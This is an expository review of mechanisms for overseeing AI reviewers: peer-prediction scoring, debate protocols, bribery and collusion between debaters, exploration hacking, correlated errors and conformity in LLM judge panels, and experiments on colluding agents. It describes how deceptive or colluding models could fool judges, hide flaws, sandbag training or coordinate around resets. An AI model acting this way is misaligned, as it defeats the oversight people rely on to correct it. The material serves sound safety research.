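Qiu and colleagues tested their score on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. They used the correct answers only to check the results afterwards. In most of their experiments they used the score to evaluate models rather than to pay them, and in one they used it as a training signal. Someone who trains the reviewers can use the score without creating receipts, because no money changes hands, but reviewers on a panel with different owners would still need to be paid.

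For the training experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then had four copies of Llama answer questions, one of them under instructions to deceive, and scored the answers with SmolLM, an expert with only 135 million parameters. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer. This restored most of the lost accuracy. Asking a model to grade each answer directly gave worse results, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge. Since three of the four copies were honest, this experiment doesn't show whether the method would work with a deceptive majority.

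In a second experiment, Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the same questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model served as the expert. The larger models generally scored higher. The correlation between score and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

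The tests of deception compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, using participants with 2 to 27 billion parameters and experts with 135 million to 7 billion. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies more on a witness than a juror who can solve the case alone, so a misleading witness does more harm to the weak juror's predictions and gets a lower score.

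A weak expert can have an advantage, but picking the wrong expert can make scores misleading. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. It was 0.24 when a 7-billion-parameter judge graded answers directly. The honest answer beat the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participant, so a noisy score on a single question is weak evidence that a model is honest.

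What matters most for collusion is the share of deceptive participants. Qiu and colleagues ran groups of four 8-billion-parameter Llama models with one, two or three deceivers:

| Deceivers out of four | Mistral expert, 7 billion parameters | SmolLM expert, 360 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One | Honest models score higher | Honest models score higher |
| Two | Deceivers score higher | Honest models score higher |
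| Three | Deceivers score higher | Mixed results |

With the larger expert, deception scores higher than honesty once half the group is deceptive. The smaller expert is more robust. With it, a deceiver would on average have scored higher by switching to honesty, even if the other deceivers carried on.

But these deceivers weren't colluding, because each followed its instructions to give a false and convincing answer without coordinating with the others. Two of them could easily give different false answers, which would make it harder for the expert to predict one from the other. If reviewers agreed in advance on the same false answer, their answers would be much easier to predict from one another. Such colluding reviewers would probably score better than the deceivers in this test, and honest reviewers might then score lower than the colluders even with the smaller expert.

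## Debate between opponents before a judge

The payment rules covered so far reward reviewers for agreeing in some way, so reviewers who coordinate can earn as much as honest ones, or more. Debate is instead a zero-sum game that rewards an agent for beating its opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue about a question in front of a human judge. The agents take turns making short statements, and the judge, who may know much less than they do, decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

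An organiser could have one agent, Alice, defend the submission and another, Bob, attack it, instead of asking five reviewers to vote. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Alice submits a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes a single library call, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the documentation describes a different version, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

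Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The agents competed to convince a judge, which was a classifier given only a few pixels of each image. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Why opponents should have nothing to agree on

The case that debate prevents coordinated misreporting rests on four premises:

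1. The payoffs add up to zero, so Alice and Bob can't both gain by hiding a flaw.
2. Alice and Bob care only about these payoffs.
3. If the submission is wrong, Bob can find a flaw and point to it.
4. The judge can tell that the flaw is real and has no stake in the verdict.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating, and the winner gains 10 units while the loser loses 10. If Bob hides a flaw in Alice's argument that would have won him the debate, he loses 10 units instead of gaining 10, which leaves him 20 worse off. Alice ends up 20 better off, so even if she gave him all of that, he would do no better than if he had revealed the flaw. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without zero-sum rewards, debaters gain an incentive to collaborate at the expense of accuracy.

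### Gains from outside the game

The payoffs add up to zero only if nobody else has a stake. The submitter gains 1,000 units if the wrong result passes, and can offer Bob 21 units to keep quiet:

| | Alice | Bob | Submitter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob reveals the flaw | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob hides it for 21 units | +10 | +11 | +979 | +1,000 |

This is less than the roughly 30 units needed to bribe three of the five reviewers when the submitter could pay only for the outcome. Bob also doesn't need to prove he kept his promise, because the submitter can read the transcript. To make the bribe unprofitable, the organiser would have to let each debater win or lose more than 500 units.

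Repeating a zero-sum debate creates no joint gain, since the payoffs still add up to zero. But repetition can let the debaters enforce a deal that benefits both in another way, such as by saving effort. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns defending flawed results, and finding the flaw takes the critic effort worth 2 units. If both always look for the flaw, each wins as critic and loses as defender. If neither looks, those outcomes are reversed, so each still wins one of every two debates but saves 2 units.

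A critic who breaks this deal earns 18 units more in that debate, but loses 20 in the next one, when the former partner catches him in turn. If δ is the chance that there will be another debate each time, and both look for flaws from then on, breaking the deal changes his expected total by

(18 − 20δ) / (1 − δ²).

This is negative when δ is above 0.9, so two agents who expect to meet repeatedly do better by not challenging each other's mistakes.

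Opponents who share a goal outside the debate can collude without a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob each value a faulty safety test passing at 25 units. If Bob keeps quiet, he loses 20 units in the debate but gains 25 outside it, so he benefits without needing a promise from Alice or sending her a message.

Alice and Bob are more likely to share such a goal if they are the same model, because both copies probably have any goal the model has besides winning. Irving and colleagues proposed self-play, in which a model trains by debating a copy of itself. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

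*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained through debate to do AI research. One of the main worries is *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids trying some successful strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want humans to know about. If neither copy of the model in a debate uses the argument, neither loses to it, and the scores look normal.

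Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that their experiments assume the debaters really oppose each other, whereas advanced agents might collaborate to deceive the judge.

### Whether the truth wins

Even between real opponents, debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a lie. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) call this the central assumption of debate and ask whether it holds for statements that nobody can easily check.

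Experiments give debate some support. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) found that debaters had an advantage when they argued for the correct answer. More skilled debaters should therefore make judges more accurate, but the effect was weak. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that, on questions with no known right answer, models argue more persuasively for what they already believe. If Alice and Bob share a false belief, this could help the wrong side. In the same study, the second debater had a significant advantage when the two spoke in turn.

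According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has improved accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when the judge had much the same information. A panel that can read the whole submission is closer to the second case.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains some of the mixed results. In tests on code and logic problems, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Debate made no difference for two pairs of models in which the critic was no better than the judge and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and leaving out the rebuttals had no measurable effect. Debate can therefore use less compute, but most of its benefit depends on one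 critic, whom the submitter can bribe.

The judge also matters, according to the October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

Competition alone doesn't guarantee that a debate is informative. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. If the judge ignores both debaters, they gain nothing by presenting good evidence, and if they present none, the judge is right to ignore them. This is the worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that other studies found informative debates.

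In tests where models had to find errors in another model's answers, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone for four of six pairs of models, on a measure that gives extra weight to finding every error. Debaters made up evidence and stated weak claims with great confidence, which harms the judge's decisions even without collusion.

### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

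Bob may also know that Alice is wrong and still be unable to show where. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. She splits the possible divisors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a divisor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but finding the divisor would take far too long. If Bob has to pick the range that contains it, he can only guess, with a one in ten chance of being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

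Their solution, first published in 2025, is to let Bob give probabilities instead of finding the flaw:

1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. A trusted random draw turns his probability into "true" or "false", and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into subclaims.
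3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A second random draw turns these into a true or false answer for each subclaim. A fixed rule works out whether the main claim would then be true.
5. Alice receives a reward for any inconsistency that she predicted, and Bob loses the same amount.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with it from step 2. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

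The reward in step 5 is

weight × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability).

The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The result is 1 for true and 0 for false.

In the prime number example, Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He gives each range a 0.9 chance of containing no divisor, and says that exactly one range contains one. Any draw from these probabilities implies that the number isn't prime, so Bob is consistent and Alice earns nothing. She then picks a range. For simplicity, suppose the judge can check it directly. If Alice says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages

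0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also averages 0. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, as long as Alice can't find it either.

An honest Alice must be able to beat a Bob who doubts everything. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, he must either contradict himself in a later round or stay wrong until a human checks. The weights grow by a factor ρ each round, so Alice gains more from Bob's eventual contradiction or error than she lost in earlier rounds.

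This works only if the argument is *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose Alice claims that most of 12 studies support a drug, and that 8 of them do. At least 2 of those 8 must be wrong for her to lose the majority. If Bob picks two of the eight at random and counts them as wrong, each is counted as wrong with probability 1/4 and the majority always disappears, so ρ = 4. The argument with ten ranges is much less stable, with ρ = 10, because one error is enough to overturn it.

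Without this condition, Bob could cast doubt on a correct argument with ten necessary steps by giving each step a probability of 0.9. These numbers would match his honest ones in the prime number example, so the protocol rejects both cases, losing some true claims but not accepting false ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument, if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. For each strategy a dishonest Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average score over many questions below this value, though she may exceed it on individual questions. He needs somewhat more computing power than she does. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. The work is theoretical and leaves experiments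 with language models for later.

### Following the rules as a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first checks ρ, a measure of how easily a few errors could overturn her conclusion. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the bottom level, a human checks one statement, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

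In the example with 12 studies, Bob picks at random one of the 8 that Alice says support the drug. If her main claim is false, she is wrong about at least 2 of those 8, so he picks one she is wrong about with probability at least 1/4. If Alice had claimed that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single error would overturn the majority and ρ would be 50. With a limit of 4 on ρ, she would lose without anyone checking a study.

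If the argument has three such levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Repeating the debate about 190 times catches it with 95% probability, whereas going through every statement at the bottom level takes 12³ = 1,728 checks. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only use human judgements and has no information about how humans reach them.

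An honest Alice always wins if she has a stable argument and can answer its subclaims. When Alice is wrong, Bob catches her with at least the stated probability, whatever she does. Li and colleagues therefore call following the rules a *dominant strategy* for both players, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the opponent does. This is only approximately true for Bob. If he knows that the fifth study is fake, he does better by picking it than by drawing at random. But with enough repetitions, random draws catch Alice almost every time, so choosing the study himself gains him little.

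### One player or a coalition

Each of these guarantees concerns a player who acts alone:

| | What it promises | What the other player does |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No player gains by changing only its own strategy | Sticks to its equilibrium strategy |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, as in prover-estimator debate | The player who commits first can't do better with a different strategy | Responds in its own interest |
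| Dominant strategy | No other strategy does better for this player | Anything |

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove a similar guarantee for an earlier protocol. The honest debater has a strategy that reaches a certain expected score whatever strategy the opponent uses.

A guarantee that holds "regardless of the opponent" protects only a player who wants to follow the rules. It doesn't cover collusion, because a coalition changes both strategies at once. To exclude collusion, a protocol needs a strong equilibrium, in which no group can change its strategies together so that every member gains. Two-player zero-sum games have this property because the players' total payoff can't grow, not because honesty is dominant. Once the submitter offers Bob 21 units, the total grows and honesty is no longer Bob's best choice.

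In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob makes the random draw. If he works for the submitter, he can pick a genuine study at every level and claim that it came up by chance. Alice then wins every debate over a false claim, as long as she includes enough true subclaims for him to pick. The bound of 1/64 holds whatever Alice does, but only if Bob draws at random.

Collusion in prover-estimator debate could be even harder to notice. Suppose Alice makes a false claim, and Bob gives it and all its subclaims a probability of 1. Alice says each time that his estimates are about right and picks a true subclaim for the human to check. She receives only the small reward from step 1, 1/ρ^(*d*+1), which is exactly what an honest Alice earns against an honest Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average score to tell whether training has succeeded, but in this case the score would wrongly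 indicate success.

Bob also gives up very little by accepting a bribe. If a correct prediction in the last round can earn up to 10 units, ρ = 4 and there are three levels, the reward from step 1 is 10/256, or about 0.04 units. Bob could earn roughly that much more by opposing Alice honestly, so a tiny bribe would be enough to stop him. The organiser could counter this by raising all the rewards, but the increase would have to be very large.

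The guarantees also cover only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a transcript conveys, because a debater can still choose which true statements to make and how to present them.

### Separate opponents, isolated copies and random checks

Separately trained opponents are less likely to share a hidden goal or the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues tested debates between models from different developers, but they measured how well the pairs found errors and did not test whether the pairs would collude. Separate training also doesn't protect against bribery, since the submitter can pay an agent from any developer.

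Using isolated copies of the debaters makes coordination harder. Holland and colleagues describe a version of doubly-efficient debate in which each debater asks a fresh copy of its opponent for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is random if at least one of the numbers is, but copies that share a plan can choose both in advance.

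Buhl and colleagues propose resetting a research agent and its data centre after each task so that it can't continue a plan from one task to the next. They note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Its copies might also coordinate without contact, because each can predict what the others will do from knowing that they run on the same model.

To detect exploration hacking, they suggest training Bob further while Alice stays the same. If Alice's score hardly falls, this is some evidence that the earlier training had not missed strong arguments. They also suggest having a trusted model make many attempts, which would set a minimum for what the debaters should be able to find. They present both ideas as early and untested. They worry that a model standing in for the human judge could collude with the debaters to misrepresent human judgement. They conclude that their whole argument is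 "not strong with current techniques".

More critics would make bribery more expensive. If ten agents could each find the flaw, and each would earn 10 units for finding it or lose 10 for missing it, the submitter would have to pay each a little over 20 units, or about 200 in total. With about 50 critics, the bribes would use up the submitter's gain of 1,000. The finding that one independent critique gives most of the benefit of a debate suggests that each critic could be fairly cheap to run. But the tests behind that finding measured the judge's accuracy, not the critics' resistance to bribes.

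An organiser could also re-examine some verdicts at random and fine any critic who missed a flaw. Suppose the organiser re-examines one verdict in ten and always discovers the truth. The submitter then expects to gain 900 units instead of 1,000, and Bob wants a bribe of 20 units plus a tenth of the fine. The bribe becomes unprofitable only if the fine is above 8,800 units, and an honest critic who overlooked a flaw would have to pay it too.

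A simpler option is to have the organiser's software make the random draw instead of Bob. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, Bob only calculates the probabilities and draws a subclaim, and the software could do both. The proof requires only that somebody draws with the right probabilities after Alice has given her answers, so the 1/64 bound would hold even if Alice and Bob worked together. Li and colleagues don't discuss this change, though in another of their proofs they treat Bob and the judge as a single honest checker. The debate would then be a random audit of Alice's argument, and the submitter would have to bribe the organiser or the person who checks the last statement.

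## Panels of models that err together without a deal

Reviewers who share a blind spot can all accept the same wrong result without any deal, which is called *correlated error*. Discussing the submission before voting can also lead to *conformity*, where reviewers who doubted the result go along with those who liked it.

One tally isn't enough to distinguish correlated errors or conformity from a deal, but records of many polls can help. Correlated errors also occur on test submissions in which nobody has a stake, conformity appears only after reviewers have seen one another's verdicts, and colluders err mainly where they profit. If B, C and D together accept 3% of flawed test submissions but 50% of one submitter's flawed submissions, an innocent blind spot is an unlikely explanation.

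A submitter can deliberately exploit a blind spot that the voting models share. If voters B, C and D all run on a model that anyone can use, the submitter can try many wrong results on its own copy and submit one that the copy accepts. The submitter will probably get all three votes without offering the voters anything, and a secret ballot doesn't make this any harder.

### How many votes a panel really has

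A common measure of correlated error is the *effective number of votes*. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

If judges err independently, averaging *n* of them divides the error variance by *n*. A correlation of ρ between their errors makes that variance 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times as large, so the panel is only as informative as a smaller number of independent judges. Nine judges with ρ = 0.44 count as 9 / 4.52 = 1.99 independent votes. Adding judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 2.3.

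If two reviewers are each wrong in 30% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 9% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.44, both are wrong in 18%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the most common label. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. Two similar datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48 votes. The figure of 0.44 comes from RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers.

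When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority was right on 72% of the pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on this dataset and 2.5 to 6.5 points better on the other three. However, an organiser needs known answers to identify that judge. Giving better judges more weight barely helped.

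Some of this correlation could arise because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli's simulation allows for difficulty but measures it by how much people disagreed, which may not be what makes a question hard for a model. Still, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

Bigger panels have the same problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes on the same kind of task. Such a panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on automatic labelling for online shops, reports that 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 votes did better together than any one of them.

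### Different developers, similar mistakes

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude and Gemini. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full nine-model panel was worth. *SynthAVE* found a larger benefit, with an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

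Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The small models in the table have between about 4 and 9 billion parameters:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Average correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
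|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models make few mistakes, but they tend to make them on the same questions. The mixed panel has far more effective votes because a leading model and a small one fail together only slightly more often than chance would predict, with an average error correlation of 0.07.

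Effective votes alone are a poor basis for choosing a panel. By the table's figures, two of the three leading models are wrong together on about 5% of questions, while two small models are wrong together on about 16%, despite their lower correlation. The three leading models were also more accurate than the mixed panel, but on a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel won by 71.3% to 68.0%.

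An organiser can sometimes increase both the diversity of a panel's errors and its accuracy. Li, Yu and Li started with the most accurate five or seven models from their pool and replaced at most two. The swaps made the panel's errors 25–56% more diverse, on a somewhat different measure, and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed models were among the six most accurate but duplicated one another's mistakes. Finding such swaps requires questions with known answers.

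### One round of discussion

Many systems let judges discuss a case before the final vote. The judges see one another's verdicts and reasons, and may change their own verdicts. Researchers often call this debate too, but these judges have no assigned sides and don't win or lose.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether computer programs were correct. They voted once without seeing one another's verdicts, then went through three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and short excerpts of their reasoning. For the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable answer in every round, the results were:

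| | First vote | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Programs decided by 4–3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The discussion made the panel far more unanimous but hardly more accurate. In the first vote, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the vote on each was unanimous, so nobody could use a split vote to spot these errors.

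The discussion also made an outside check useless. Shu ran a fifth of the available tests on each program and replaced one judge's vote with the result, trying each of the seven judges in turn. One vote can change only a 4–3 decision. Before the discussion, the replacement changed 8 of 2,037 decisions, all for the better, though these involved only two programs. After the discussion, it changed none.

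Did the judges persuade one another? Shu repeated the second vote under different conditions, on 280 programs with usable answers in all of them:

| What the judges saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | about 90% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | about 94% |

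In the first vote, 43.2% of these verdicts were unanimous, so a second look alone produced about four fifths of the increase. Conformity therefore explains less of the increase than the first results suggest. Peers did influence which way judges moved. In the random condition, 89.5% of the changes went towards the displayed majority, even though that majority carried no information. Seeing the actual reasons added only about four percentage points.

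The 291 programs were easier than average. Shu dropped the rest of the original 600 because at least one judge, usually the same one, gave an unreadable answer, which happened more often on disputed programs. When Shu left that judge out, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round.

### What agents keep when they give in

When a model drops its objection and votes with the others, the answer it reaches internally may have changed, or only the answer it gives. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looks for this difference inside four open models, using questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as which country Mozart's birthplace is in today. To answer "Austria", a model first has to work out "Salzburg", which appears nowhere in the conversation.

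The model answered alone, three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. At that moment, Ni and Zou used a method called the Jacobian lens to estimate from the model's internal state which words it was ready to say. They checked how often the intermediate step was among the top 100 candidates and subtracted the rate for an unrelated name:

| Model | Gave in | Gave in with its own first answer hidden | Intermediate step found after giving in | The same, with the first answer hidden |
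|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

So a model can state the majority's answer while still working out a step that leads to its original answer. This doesn't show that the model still believes its original answer, or even that the answer is still present inside it. Ni and Zou first tried to read the answer directly, but their method failed a basic check. Strengthening the intermediate step inside the model restored the original answer in some cases for the two Qwen models, but not for Gemma or Llama.

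An organiser can't simply count these hidden opinions instead of the stated ones. When copies of each model discussed questions freely, votes based on the internal readings were slightly less accurate than the stated votes after one round. Whether agents can see their own earlier answers matters more in practice. Hiding those answers made three of the four models give in more often, and in Qwen3.5-4B the rate rose more than tenfold.

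### The price of withheld dissent

Conformity does the most harm when the majority is wrong and a minority knows better. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model this with three rates:

- *c* is the chance that an agent who disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is the chance that such an agent then adopts that answer privately too.
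- γ is the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer.

When almost everyone is wrong, the share of agents who privately hold the right answer grows each round by a factor of about

1 − *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × γ.

The minority grows only if this is above 1, which requires *c* to be below the critical rate

*c** = γ / (γ + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical rate of withheld dissent is 55%. A small correct minority grows by 27% per round if agents withhold 30% of their dissent, but shrinks by 28% if they withhold 80%.

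Mansuri and colleagues tested this with nine models. In the main task, five agents chose between two job candidates. Their shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, but their private notes together showed that the other was stronger. The further withholding rose above the critical rate, the less discussion improved the group's decisions. In a separate experiment with four of the models, forcing agents to state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit. Forcing them to state their private answers helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three were already doing so.

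Agents withheld dissent less when told that a lone correct dissent is worth more than agreement. Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also made discussion more useful, because with reasoning on they adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own view. The private answers came from a separate question that promised secrecy, so they may not reflect what a model actually thinks. The count of withheld dissent also includes agents that new evidence had persuaded.

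### Debate against a plain vote

If discussion can both spread and correct mistakes, is it better than simply counting the first votes? Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions:

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

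Choi and colleagues explain this by treating an agent's belief as a set of counts. Suppose A's belief is worth three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then hears from a peer that is also right 60% of the time, and adds one count for whatever the peer says. A's chance of being right becomes 4/6 with probability 0.6 and 3/6 with probability 0.4, and the average is

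0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

On average, A is no better off than before. The model assumes that agents only count answers and don't judge the arguments, so it can't rule out that good arguments help. But it fits the experiments, in which the average agent's accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

Discussion did help in some tests. On questions from professional medicine, Qwen agents scored up to 81.6% with debate and 79.4% with voting. When the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the figures were 84.2% and 82.4%. Mansuri and colleagues found large gains from discussion on HiddenBench, a test in which each agent holds a clue that rules out one wrong option.

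The agents in HiddenBench have different information to share. Five reviewers who have all read the same submission mostly have opinions to exchange, and a vote already combines those. Discussion is more promising if one reviewer has run the code, another has checked the data and a third has compared the result with earlier work.

### Sealed ballots before discussion

The panel can keep the benefits of both methods by voting first:

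1. Each reviewer judges the submission alone and submits a ballot before it sees any other verdict.
2. The organiser records these ballots and runs its outside checks, starting with the submissions on which the reviewers disagree.
3. The reviewers may then share evidence and vote again. The organiser keeps the second result separate from the first.

Shu's results support checking verdicts before step 3, and before asking reviewers to reconsider, even if each does so alone. Some unanimous verdicts need checking too, because independent ballots don't remove shared blind spots. In Shu's first vote, 8 of the 24 wrong verdicts were unanimous. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a system that checks risky acceptances of factual claims against evidence, even when the judges agree.

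Using different models helps with those blind spots if the organiser measures their errors instead of relying on brand names. A weaker model may be more useful as an alarm than as an equal voter. If three leading models accept a result and a small one with different weaknesses rejects it, the organiser could check the result without letting the small model decide.

The ballots in step 1 have to stay hidden from the other reviewers only until everyone has voted. After that, nothing A learns about the other verdicts can change its first ballot, so commit-and-reveal is enough here. It doesn't stop a briber, who can wait until the votes are public before paying.

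Permanently secret ballots do not reduce correlated error or conformity, since neither depends on proof of how anyone voted. Reviewers who talk before the vote can conform under MACI as easily as with open ballots. To keep discussion from influencing the votes, the organiser would have to close the poll before any discussion begins, because MACI voters can replace their votes until the poll closes.

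Even when a panel needs protection from bribery, its operators can measure the mistakes its reviewers share by first testing them with open votes on cases with known answers. Colluders can behave well during such a test, but reviewers that share a blind spot without colluding have no reason to hide it. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the number of effective votes stabilized after about 200 cases.

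## Experiments with colluding AI agents and with deterrents

Collusion is harder to measure than shared blind spots, because an experimenter has to give agents something to gain from coordinating and then distinguish collusion from ordinary teamwork. Several teams tried to do this in 2026 with agents that shared out jobs, played games or checked each other's work, but none tested a panel of agents that an outsider was trying to bribe.

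### Talking about collusion and acting on it

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents cooperative jobs, such as dividing up software tasks. The agents discussed who would do what, and then each chose a task. The experimenters added a private channel between two random agents, without suggesting a use for it, and compared the results with runs on the same tasks without the channel.

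The experimenters measured words and actions separately. GPT-5.4 read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. For actions, they calculated each agent's *regret*, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. If A and B each have a regret of 1 and C, D and E each have a regret of 3, the advantage of A and B is 3 − 1 = 2.

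| Effect of adding the private channel, averaged over 19 models | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion score of the messages | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Advantage of the pair | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The messages sounded more collusive, but the pair didn't reliably gain anything. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce. When the experimenters instead told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 models.

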